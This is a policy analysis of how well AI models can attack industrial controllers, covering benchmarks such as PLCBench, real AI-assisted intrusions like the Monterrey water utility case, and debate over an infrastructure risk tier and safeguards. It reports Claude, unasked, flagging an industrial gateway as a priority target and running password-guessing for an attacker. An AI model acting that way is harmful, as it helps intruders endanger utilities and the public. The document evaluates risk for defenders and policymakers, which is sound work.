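| Forescout | With a person guiding it | Developing an attack on a PLC | Help for a human attacker |
| CritBench, live tasks | Connected to a simulated device | A changed setting | Controller interaction |
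| PLCBench | Connected to a real PLC | A harmful state lasting 30 seconds | Sustained effect |

The access a model starts with can determine whether it succeeds. GPT-5.5 failed Cooling Tower at the IT steps but succeeded in 79 percent of its PLCBench runs, where it started with access to the PLC. A developer that had run only Cooling Tower might have underestimated the danger GPT-5.5 posed to the many controllers exposed on the open internet.

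These scores can't be combined to give the probability of a real attack succeeding. Multiplying the 30 percent success rate on Cooling Tower by GPT-5.5's 79 percent, for example, gives 24 percent, but this isn't the chance that a full attack would succeed, because the two figures come from different models and Cooling Tower already includes control equipment. An attacker could also try several plants, and a defender could interrupt any of the attempts.

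The gap between the best commercial models and those anyone can download also varies with the test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, based on short hacking tasks and simulated networks. If that gap applied to Cooling Tower, a downloadable model could finish it by about the end of 2026. But AISI cautions that the past gap does not predict whether downloadable models will match the large advances of spring 2026.

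Downloadable models appear to be far behind the leading models on industrial tasks. In PLCBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, succeeded 5 times, while GPT-5.5, released within days of it, succeeded 38 times. In the Frenos study, the top three models overall produced a successful plan in about 90 percent of attempts, compared with 36 percent for the best downloadable model from outside the United States and 5 percent for the best American downloadable model. This gap matters for safeguards because a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

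### Why there are so few tests

Realistic equipment is expensive and slow to use. A tester can copy a simulated office onto rented computers and run hundreds of attempts at once, but a physical PLC can handle only one at a time. The 240 runs in PLCBench occupied the four PLCs for 118 hours. Zhou and colleagues also had to load a control program onto each PLC for each process, check that the two worked together, and restore the original settings after every run. A fifth PLC would have required four more setups and 60 more runs.

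AI companies mostly don't own such equipment. Anthropic acknowledges that PNNL provided a more realistic setting than an AI company would have had, and that neither organization could have done the work alone. PNNL runs its model plant for CISA, so this test depended on a facility the government had already paid for.

Industrial plants also differ from one another more than offices do, so testers learn less from a replica of a single plant. In PLCBench, agents that could communicate with one PLC often couldn't communicate with another, even when both controlled the same process. A developer would need to test a model on many kinds of equipment before concluding that it can't attack industrial systems.

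Tests on working plants would be realistic, but Sabin notes that even a failed attack might interrupt a service. Zhou and colleagues simulated their processes to avoid damaging equipment.

Researchers also have good reason to withhold some details. Zhou and colleagues plan to release their test software and a version that runs without real PLCs, but they are withholding the commands that worked against specific equipment. These omissions make it harder for others to repeat a result or find mistakes in it. Frenos went further and withheld the names of its models, which makes its figures much less useful for deciding whether a particular model needs stronger safeguards.

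### What remains untested

None of these studies measured a model's ability to defeat a separate safety system. In PLCBench, the protective logic was part of the same program that controlled the process. A hazardous plant often has an independent system that would still act if an attacker took over the main PLC. The attackers behind Triton had the time and money to study such a system, but they triggered shutdowns instead of defeating it. A model that scored perfectly on PLCBench might fail in the same way.

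PLCBench also had no operators watching a screen, ready to stop a pump or take over by hand, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure how quickly someone would have needed to respond. In 40 of the 115 runs where an agent held the process in an abnormal state for five seconds, it did not hold the final target state for 30 seconds. Operators might have prevented some of the successes, or might not have noticed anything in so short a time. A longer test with trained staff could settle this and show whether a model can hide its changes, as Stuxnet did.

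None of the studies followed a complete attack from the open internet to lasting physical harm. Cooling Tower starts inside the network, PLCBench starts at the PLC, and Booz Allen's timed example starts after someone has breached the perimeter. A complete test would need a defended office network, a barrier between it and the plant, real controllers, an independent safety system and people on duty. Zero Energy has some of the defences but no plant. In May the AI Security Institute was developing ranges with active defences. Adding such defences to an industrial range would fill part of the gap.

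Physical damage is also largely untested. Booz Allen's models moved a robot arm, but that does not show a model could wear out a turbine or burst a pipe. Doing so would take knowledge of materials and of how the machine fails. Simulations can cover some of this if engineers model the failure accurately, but they may have little data on rare failures.

Tests of a single plant also provide little evidence about attacks on many at once. An agent with a 10 percent chance of success at each plant would disrupt ten out of a hundred on average, and a human team might not have time to try that many. Whether this would happen in practice depends on how similar the plants are and how soon the first few victims warn the others.

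The Cooling Tower, CritBench and PLCBench results all come from models older than Astra, which is far better than GPT-5.5's successor at breaking into ordinary software. Astra might also do better than the older models on industrial equipment, but the evidence is indirect. OpenAI could find out with fairly little effort by running Astra on PLCBench, which Zhou and colleagues designed so that testers can swap in a new model without changing anything else.

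## What real attacks on infrastructure show about AI's part

In the best-documented AI-assisted attack on a utility, the attacker never reached the control equipment. In a later campaign, attackers used AI-written scripts to read and change values on programmable logic controllers (PLCs) at American sites, but the agencies that disclosed it reported no physical effect. A group linked to Iran disrupted water and energy sites in 2026, but the official account of its attacks doesn't mention AI.

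### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker targeted nine Mexican federal, state and municipal agencies. According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), the attacker stole hundreds of millions of citizens' records and used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for most of the technical work, but hacked several victims manually. Gambit Security uncovered the campaign after recovering a large collection of the attacker's material. It asked Dragos to help with one victim, the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area.

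Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on an analysis of more than 350 items, most of them malicious scripts that the models had written. The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between control equipment and the office and lets staff monitor and control the equipment through a web page. The attacker had not asked about operational technology (OT), according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, but Claude identified the gateway as important to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a priority target.

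Claude identified that only a single password protected the gateway. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated login attempts, all of which failed. The attacker then went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had entered the OT network or seen how the plant was running.

The failure is weak evidence about the model's limits, because the outcome depended on the utility's choice of password. If the gateway had kept a factory password, as some of the devices in Minnesota apparently did, the same steps would probably have worked. The attacker would then have had to learn what the equipment did and how to misuse it, and the case doesn't show how much Claude could have helped with that.

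The January date is for the utility. The wider campaign ran from December to February, so a report that gives another month may be referring to the campaign. Dragos found no link to any known group, and the main clue SecurityWeek mentions is the attacker's consistent use of Spanish. Blaming a particular government or gang therefore goes beyond Dragos' evidence.

### New to the attacker but not to the world

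Dragos concluded that AI had made operational technology (OT) more visible to an attacker who showed no meaningful knowledge of it, but that current models provide no novel capabilities specific to industrial control systems. These conclusions are compatible because AI helped this attacker recognise an industrial gateway, which any specialist could already do.

The same applies to the attacker's other tools. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program with 49 modules, all built on publicly available techniques, and kept improving it as the attacker reported what had failed. Dragos judged that this reduced days or weeks of development to hours. Another program, for controlling hacked computers, went from basic to professional within two days.

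Cybersecurity Dive calls the attack a "sophisticated takeover attempt", whereas Dragos says the techniques were not what made it unusual. In the same article, Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies argues that attackers no longer need specialised industrial knowledge. The Monterrey attack supports this for finding the equipment, but not for manipulating a physical process, because the attacker never got that far.

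A hazard tier limited to things nobody could do before would exclude the help Claude gave in Monterrey. A tier based on uplift over what a person could do alone might include it, but drafters would have to decide which person to use for comparison, since an industrial engineer would have gained much less than this attacker did.

The Monterrey attack also shows that a model can introduce an infrastructure target. The attacker had already chosen the utility, but Claude picked out the gateway. A filter that checked only the user's messages for mentions of industrial equipment would have missed this, but one that also checked Claude's answers could have caught the recommendation.

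Dragos added that it had not observed AI agents compromising or disrupting infrastructure on their own. Its evidence comes from early 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview and Astra were available, so its conclusion about "current models" doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### Attacks on American controllers

The most damaging officially documented campaign of 2026 had begun by March. In *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the FBI, CISA and five other American agencies describe attacks on internet-exposed PLCs in the water, energy and government sectors. The attackers changed or deleted parts of the controllers' programs and falsified the data on operators' screens. A few victims had their operations disrupted and lost money.

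Some of the changes disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without warning. At one site the attackers left the normal program running but added instructions that overrode its safety limits. This is process manipulation, or at least preparation for it, and goes well beyond switching off a pump. The agencies report no deaths or injuries.

Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) covers CyberAv3ngers, a group that American agencies have tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026), a summary of that research, says the group spent 18 months building up a changing set of rented servers loaded with engineering software. The group used the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to badly configured programmable logic controllers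 (PLCs) and needed no custom malware. Neither report mentions AI, and the group's known methods didn't require it.

CyberAv3ngers also had years of practice. In a campaign that began in November 2023, the group compromised at least 75 devices and was best known for putting political messages on their screens. By 2026, according to IntelFusions, it was altering control and safety logic. A group can make that progress without AI, though AI may have helped CyberAv3ngers prepare.

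The attacks continued through the year. CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA*). On 4 December, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported that researchers were more concerned because the attackers had expanded their capabilities.

American agencies did report AI use in another case. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, published by the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA on 19 August 2026, warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers in the United States. The most targeted sectors were manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial facilities. The attackers looked for exposed or poorly protected controllers, then used scripts disguised as monitoring tools to read and write data on them.

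Reading and writing data on a PLC counts as access to OT, so AI-written code got further here than Claude did in Monterrey. But the agencies thought the attackers were probably studying the sites and testing their tools to prepare for later disruption. They list equipment damage and safety incidents only as possible outcomes. The targeted PLC models include safety controllers, but the agencies don't describe any interference with a safety system.

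The agencies write that AI "dramatically" reduces the expertise and time needed to develop such scripts, but they give no figures. The claim is plausible, since Claude gave similar help in the PNNL trial and in the Forescout study that Jones reported. But without knowing who wrote the August scripts, nobody can tell whether AI helped a beginner do something they couldn't do before or saved an expert a few hours of work.

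### Whether the two campaigns are connected

*AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) presents the August scripts as part of the wave of attacks on American water systems. The link is possible, because the Iranian-affiliated attackers also targeted one of the Siemens models in the August warning. But the agencies named no attacker in August, and the August attackers wrote their own scripts around freely available code, while the Iranian-affiliated group used the manufacturers' programming software. One group could have used both, but the overlap in targeted equipment is not enough to show that it did.

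The distinction affects how much harm one can attribute to AI. Sabin reports that hackers changed the water pressure in some towns and that officials told residents to boil water as a precaution. AI contributed to a physical effect if the same people used the August scripts for those attacks. Otherwise, as far as is publicly known, the scripts were used only for reconnaissance and testing.

Sabin also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant without affecting the wider electricity supply. A specialist at the industrial security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. The type of plant, the devices involved and any role for AI remained unknown.

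### The autumn warnings

By autumn 2026, officials were more worried about AI agents than about scripts that a model had written in advance. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about agents on 24 November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in "multiple sectors" had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI agent carry out many of the steps in an attack.

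The NCSC said the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that the agents' tools gave them "no new capability". AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some incidents caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold in a network. It doesn't identify the victims, so it's unclear whether the downtime affected essential services.

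Three weeks earlier, Martin had reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the growing number of flaws AI was uncovering. The two statements are compatible if the attackers were still mainly using old weaknesses. NCSC also warned in November, in *Cyber chief*, that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, which suggests it expected worse than the incidents it had already seen.

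On 5 December, the FBI warned that attackers had targeted "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement" since at least October (quoted in Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The bureau calls the attacks "SI-enabled" because a Trump administration order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

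Much of the FBI's warning concerns ARTEX, an AI tool for testing an organisation's defences, which attackers adopted within weeks of its release in July. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), an operator sets a goal and an AI agent pursues it, often against many targets at once. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

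"AI-enabled" can therefore describe very different attacks. In Monterrey, a person worked with Claude throughout the intrusion. The Siemens scripts could run without a model once the attackers had them, while ARTEX uses a model to make decisions during the attack. A test of how well an AI agent attacks a network by itself would be most relevant to ARTEX and least relevant to the Siemens scripts.

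The press accounts of the FBI's warning mostly concern IT. In *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, Constantin (2026) describes agents that try new login details, combine small configuration errors to gain administrator control and steal data. Skinner says the advice is aimed particularly at organisations that run online applications and cloud services. The FBI named no victims, so the warning doesn't establish that any of these attackers reached OT.

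The mention of critical infrastructure doesn't settle this, because government is one of the 16 sectors the US puts in that category, so an attack on a county's email server would count. CISA was slightly more specific in an alert earlier that week. It said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations, but according to The Hacker News, it gave no total and didn't separate attempts from break-ins.

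Some private companies have published figures that show why it matters whether one counts targets or organisations with malware. CrowdStrike found that a China-based group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine of them. The number of targets was therefore over 20 times the number of organisations with malware.

Microsoft reported that another group, which it describes as aligned with the Chinese state, used ARTEX in an attack involving ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software. AI agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers. In several attacks, the group gained high-level access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The Hacker News doesn't describe any access to OT in either case, but an IT supplier's customers could include hospitals or water companies.

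### How far AI got

The table separates what the attackers achieved from what investigators have publicly linked to AI.

| Case | Furthest point the attackers reached | Furthest point publicly linked to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey, January 2026 | IT intrusion, with a failed attempt to enter OT | The same |
| Siemens PLCs, August 2026 | Access to OT | The same |
| Iranian-affiliated campaign, 2026 | Physical effect, in a few cases | None |
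| British power plant, 2026 | A reported four-day shutdown, by unknown means | None |
| ARTEX attacks reported by CrowdStrike and Microsoft, 2026 | IT intrusion | The same |
| Incidents in the NCSC, CISA and FBI warnings, autumn 2026 | IT intrusion, data theft and some downtime | The same, though the accounts lack detail |

No case in the table has both an established use of AI and an established physical effect. Public evidence from real attacks therefore shows less than laboratory tests, in which GPT-5.5 sustained harmful changes to simulated processes in most of its PLCBench runs.

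One possible reason is that attackers are not using the models that are best at industrial work. NCSC attributed the autumn attacks partly to cheap open models and partly to illegally resold access to commercial ones. The open models appear to lag far behind on industrial tasks. If model choice is the main reason, attacks on OT could become more common as downloadable models improve. Another possibility is that most attackers want money or information, which they can get more easily from IT, in which case better models would make less difference.

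Experienced attackers may also have little need for AI when so many PLCs are exposed. The Iranian-affiliated group tampered with alarms using ordinary engineering software. AI could still let less experienced people do the same, or let one group attack many more sites. The cases so far provide some evidence that AI increases attackers' speed and reach on IT networks, but little evidence about whether it does so on OT networks.

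### Why the evidence is incomplete

Investigators usually learn about AI use only if they recover the attacker's tools or logs. The Monterrey case is unusually clear because Gambit found so much of both. A PLC's records might show that someone changed a value, but not whether a person or a model worked out which value to change. The attackers in the Iranian-affiliated campaign may therefore have used AI even though the account of it doesn't mention any.

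AI use in attacks on PLCs could be common but look rare if investigators seldom recover the attackers' tools. Suppose AI helped with half of 100 attacks, and investigators recovered the tools in one attack out of 20. They would have tools from five attacks and would expect to find AI in only two or three of them.

Investigators can also wrongly attribute code to AI. The American agencies did not explain how they concluded that AI had written the Siemens scripts. They may have had good evidence, such as an attacker's conversations with a model, and withheld it to protect a source. If they relied on the style of the code, they could have mistaken a person's work for a model's, or the reverse.

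Records of ARTEX are easier to find but also incomplete. Constantin reports that the tool's name can appear in the labels it sends to a server, but that attackers may replace those labels with harmless-looking ones, so a search for the name would mostly find careless users. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 publicly exposed ARTEX control pages, but that count includes pages run by researchers and authorised testers as well as attackers.

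Failed attacks on OT probably go unreported more often than successful ones. The password attempts in Monterrey became public because the same attacker had stolen a large amount of government data. If the attacker had only tried the gateway and then given up, the utility might never have noticed, or might have had no reason to report it. Known cases may therefore understate how often attackers use AI to look for OT and overstate how often they succeed.

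Many of the people who interpret these incidents work for companies that sell defences. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, and its report on Monterrey recommends such monitoring. Its judgement that the models provided no novel industrial capability is more credible because a more alarming conclusion would have suited its business better. Most of the experts in Sabin's article work for security companies, including the one who linked the British and American attacks.

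Later accounts can also report a warning as confirmed harm. An AI-generated explanation in OECD's *AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2026) claims that the use of AI in the Siemens campaign had "already resulted in harm or disruption", but the agencies had reported reconnaissance and testing. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, more accurately describes the same activity as primarily preparation "rather than confirmed destructive attacks". A drafter who relied on the OECD entry would count the campaign as an AI-assisted attack with physical consequences, which the official evidence does not establish.

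## Arguments for and against a separate infrastructure tier

No researcher, company or agency seems to have published a full argument for giving attacks on infrastructure a severity tier of their own. A supporter could build one from four claims, some of which have named advocates:

- An attack on infrastructure does graver harm than an equally skilled attack elsewhere.
- Attacking infrastructure takes skills that general cyber tests miss.
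- A developer can tell before release whether a model belongs in the tier.
- Putting a model in the tier would change what the developer does.

The argument depends on all four. For example, the existing cyber tiers are enough if general tests already catch every dangerous model, and a separate tier serves no purpose if nothing changes when a model reaches it.

### Graver harm for the same skill

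Many attacks on infrastructure do little damage. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, often through devices that had default passwords or no password. OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free model use and technical help. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), teams fixed problems while the water systems kept running. That account covers the repairs but not the attacks, though Braham's water plant and the smaller Polish heating plant also recovered quickly.

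These cases are weaker evidence against the claim than they seem, because the claim is about attacks of equal skill. Someone who tries a default password on a shop's refrigeration controller is also unlikely to do much harm.

Quick recovery also depends on the attack being short. The industry group OT Cyber Coalition cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15 percent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*). Some of the others could presumably keep part of their service going, but the figure suggests that the manual work that rescued Braham might not last through an attack that kept staff from their controls for a week.

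Flaws in widely used software may do more harm than an attack on any one utility. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives the example of Log4j, a component of many programs. A flaw in Log4j put millions of systems at risk in 2021. IAPS thinks two or three times as many such flaws would overwhelm the people who have to patch them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, counts WannaCry and NotPetya, which both relied on a leaked Windows exploit, among the most damaging attacks in recent history.

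Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early use of its strongest hacking models so that they can find and fix flaws in their own software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic doesn't explain how it reached the figure or what counts as being affected. But even a hundredth of it would be a million people, while the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid cut off power to about 225,000 customers.

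A supporter of the tier could answer that much of this harm comes from disrupted infrastructure. WannaCry, for example, affected English patients because their hospitals ran Windows. But by that reasoning, almost every serious exploit would count as an attack on infrastructure, leaving few "elsewhere" for comparison.

A better reply is cascading failure, in which the loss of one service stops others. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the August warning about Siemens controllers listed "cascading impacts across interconnected systems" among the possible results of an attack.

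Cascades make harm grow faster than the length of an outage. Suppose a power cut stops a town's water pump, and the tower holds 12 hours of water. If the cut lasts six hours, the town still has water throughout. If it lasts 18 hours, the town has no water for the last six, and a hospital that can't operate without running water has to send patients away. The second outage is three times as long as the first but does more than three times as much harm. By contrast, a retailer whose tills fail for 18 hours loses sales, but its neighbours can go on trading.

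Cascading failures can also start in ordinary software, as with the faulty CrowdStrike update. The danger machinery poses to life is a stronger argument for a separate tier, because ordinary software is less likely to pose it. Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever, But There's a Gap* contrasts a computer that needs a reboot after a crash with a turbine that spins out of control. Nozomi sells industrial security, and no cyberattack on control equipment is publicly known to have killed anyone. Even so, an attack on industrial equipment could cause an explosion, which stealing a database can't do.

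The sectors most exposed to attack don't always have the most dangerous machinery. WaterISAC's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a briefing for American water utilities, relays the view that power, telecoms and finance are the most exposed to attacks using the new models, although banks have little machinery to sabotage. It also notes a particular risk to sectors that depend on old operational technology (OT), such as water and pipelines.

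The claim about harm is therefore doubtful for typical attacks but convincing for the worst ones, which may be enough for a tier meant to prevent disasters.

### Skills that general tests miss

Nozomi argues that finding flaws in operational technology (OT) often requires direct access to the hardware and an understanding of how that hardware interacts with the physical world. Zhou and colleagues argue that evaluations may misjudge physical risk if they stop once a model has exploited software or a controller has accepted the model's command.

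The main objection to a separate tier is that general hacking skill carries over to industrial systems. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief who now works for the device security company Finite State, said that much of what his company sees in OT "does not require anything particularly novel" (Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*). He expects AI mainly to increase the number and pace of ordinary attacks. Attackers also usually reach the equipment through IT systems, which is where two models got stuck on the AI Security Institute's industrial range.

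General skill can carry over to industrial systems. A model that can break into browsers and operating systems can get into many of the computers that staff use to supervise a plant. A model that reads code and technical documents well can study a controller's manual, its built-in software, or a manufacturer's patch that reveals where the flaw was. Harry Thomas of Frenos told Alspach that attackers once had to learn some of this from an engineer who knew the system, and that obscurity no longer reliably protects operational technology (OT).

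A model can also learn by experiment, as some agents did in PLCBench. Part of their method came from the testers, who instructed them to change one value or a small group at a time, read it back and then check how the process responded. The testers also supplied public software libraries for communicating with PLCs. A real attacker could provide the same help, so it doesn't make the result less worrying.

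Easier access to expertise also changes which targets are worth attacking. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security gave the example of a system with only 12 copies in the world. Attackers used to have little reason to spend weeks learning about it, because the knowledge would be useless anywhere else. Wieczorek says it now takes "$3 and three minutes" with a language model, though he presumably didn't mean those figures literally.

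Supporters of the tier can reply that manuals don't describe the particular plant. An attacker may know what a relief valve does and how to send commands to a certain make of controller, but not which stored value opens the valve at this site or what happens downstream when it opens. Lee writes in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that state-backed attackers are already mapping physical control loops. They would have less reason to do that if they could learn enough from published documents.

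AI can also help with this kind of knowledge if the attacker steals the right files. GPT-5.1 answered nearly all of Keppler and colleagues' questions about configuration files from substation devices. But files may leave out what an engineer knows from experience, such as how long a reactor takes to overheat or which alarm the operators have learned to ignore. The argument from plant knowledge is more persuasive for attacks meant to cause a dangerous failure than for attacks that only stop or erase equipment.

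Even though the skills differ, a browser test could stand in for an industrial one if the models that do best against browsers were always the best at sabotaging plants. GPT-5.5 fits that pattern, since it was among the strongest models on general cyber tests in the spring and was far ahead of the other four models in PLCBench. Downloadable models fit it less well because they seem to lag further behind on industrial tasks than on general ones. A general test would therefore overstate their skill at sabotage, which is a fairly safe mistake.

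Missing a model with modest general skills but strong industrial ones would be dangerous. IAPS relays experts' warning that Chinese cyber ranges built for practising attacks on infrastructure could produce data for training such a model. A tier in an American company's safety framework would not prevent this, because a government training a model for its own attacks would not consult the framework. A commercial developer might create a similar model by accident, for example by training it to help engineers run factories. Nobody has publicly reported such a case, but detecting one would be the clearest use for a separate test.

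### Judging a model before release

Low test scores are a poor reason to keep a model out of the tier. IAPS treats test results as the least a model can do. It notes that some scores rose by up to 59 percent when the AI Security Institute let models use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. Smaller models have also completed other cyber ranges when researchers added software to coordinate their work.

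A low score can also go out of date quickly. ASD had cited failures on the industrial range as a sign that existing defences still slowed attackers down, but a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished the range within weeks of those failures.

How much a failed test should reassure a developer depends on how many dangerous models the test detects. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 out of 100 models could sabotage a plant, and that a model passes the test by showing it can. If the test detects half of the dangerous models and never passes a model that couldn't do it, 10 models pass and 90 fail, and 10 of those 90 are dangerous. Failing the test then lowers a model's chance of being dangerous from 20 percent to 11 percent. If the test detected nine in ten dangerous models, failing it would lower the chance to about 2 percent. Nobody knows the real detection rate of any industrial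 test, so nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth.

A developer could deal with this by requiring proof of safety. OpenAI did something similar in August when it tightened its controls because it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical. But so few industrial tests exist that a developer can't rule out industrial sabotage for any model that is very good at general hacking. It would have to put all such models in the infrastructure tier, which would then cover much the same models as the Critical tier.

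One reply is that a tier would create demand for better tests, because companies and governments seldom pay to measure something that affects no decision. Nobody seems to have published this argument about infrastructure, but nuclear weapons offer a partial precedent. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on tests for nuclear risks, where an AI company lacks the facilities and secret knowledge to design realistic tests alone. Infrastructure poses a similar problem, and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has tested Claude on its model water plant.

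However, that trial, CritBench and PLCBench all came about without an infrastructure tier. Governments could also create demand for tests without one. IAPS recommends joint testing programmes that combine expertise from CISA, the NSA and the Department of Energy. A tier might also create demand for bad tests. A company that has to show its model is below the tier has a reason to choose a test the model will fail, so someone other than the company would need to provide the tests.

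The cost of testing is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, at least for PLCBench, which took about 24 hours of controller time per model. A laboratory with working controllers could test another model in about a day, even if it ran them one at a time. To test for the worst cases, a developer would need a realistic plant with an independent safety system, which would cost far more to build.

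### Refusals and monitoring

Most of the safeguards for a highly capable model don't depend on what it might attack. Strong protection for the model's weights keeps them from thieves, whether the thieves want to rob banks or black out a city. OpenAI's isolated test environments and restricted network access for Astra also apply whatever the target. An infrastructure tier would add nothing to these controls for a model that already has them.

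Developers can make refusals and monitoring depend on the target without a separate infrastructure tier. Anthropic's filters already do this, although its voluntary policy has no cyber tier. A tier would add to these safeguards only if it made such filters compulsory or extended them to a model that is weaker at general hacking but good with industrial equipment.

Stricter filters would also hinder defenders, who may ask the same questions as attackers. Anthropic wrote in June that it had not built safeguards robust enough for a general release of models as capable as Mythos and that, as far as it knew, no other AI developer had either. It said this was partly because such safeguards have to be precise as well as strong.

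Industrial defenders may lose more from refusals than others. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that many old systems can't easily be replaced, and that some can't be separated from the rest of the network without causing serious operational problems. Their owners protect them with complicated workarounds. Wieczorek thinks AI agents could design protections for a system that has only 12 copies, work that no security company would find worth doing by hand. A filter that blocked detailed questions about unusual controllers would stop some of this work.

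Some security experts and open-source developers go further, and Nolan reports their view that the world would be safer if Anthropic released Mythos to everyone, so that all defenders could use it to find flaws. Research by the security company AISLE gives them some support, because openly available models could detect several of the flaws Anthropic had highlighted. But AISLE's researchers gave the models only the sections of code that they already knew contained the flaws. Searching millions of lines for an unknown flaw is much harder, so restricting Mythos probably denied attackers something useful for a while.

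### Early access for utilities and equipment makers

A separate tier could make the most difference to defenders' access. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with roughly 50 initial partners. IAPS found that the partners it could identify were mainly IT companies, and that large makers of industrial equipment such as Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric appeared to be missing. Nozomi publicly made the same complaint.

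Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) reported in May that OT companies had raised their exclusion in roundtables and listening sessions. The report relies on four unnamed people. One said that those who decided on early access "weren't thinking in those terms", and two said that the companies were already in the process of getting access.

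The complaint seems to have been mostly right. Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* says that 40 vendors received early access, including some in industrial automation. This fits with IAPS's account if the automation vendors were among the partners whose names were not public. Anthropic acknowledged in June that its first group had underrepresented power, water and healthcare. It then added about 150 organisations in those and other industries, eight weeks after the original announcement. Nozomi Networks has since joined, and Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense* describes how the company tested frontier AI on its own platform as part of the project.

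Both sides can cite this episode. Opponents of the tier can point out that Anthropic corrected the omission within two months without one. Supporters can answer that a company with an infrastructure tier would have had to think about OT before April, and that the unnamed source said such thinking was lacking. That answer is plausible, but OpenAI's conduct suggests that a tier is not the only way to get a company to consider OT.

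On 3 September OpenAI committed $1 billion through its Daybreak programme to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources. The programme gives priority to operators of essential services, such as water systems and power grids, and to other groups including local governments and small banks. Its Daybreak Blue access level uses OpenAI's ordinary models for common defensive work, while Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive tasks. Later that month, OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to help defend civilian infrastructure.

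OpenAI did this although its cyber tiers don't single out infrastructure. Outside pressure may have helped. The open letter of August 2026, which OpenAI signed, called on AI companies to provide responsible access to their models, especially for critical infrastructure organisations (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services*). Separately, the American government announced Gold Eagle in July, a clearinghouse that uses frontier models to send defenders information about threats and how to fix them, according to S&P Global.

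Access to Mythos alone won't protect a plant if its operator can't act on the findings. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, told Nextgov/FCW that companies with access to Mythos would still have to decide what to fix first. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) noted in April that the model could help water and gas suppliers with few resources, but that the government had cut CISA, the agency that would lead such an effort, and was in a dispute with Anthropic.

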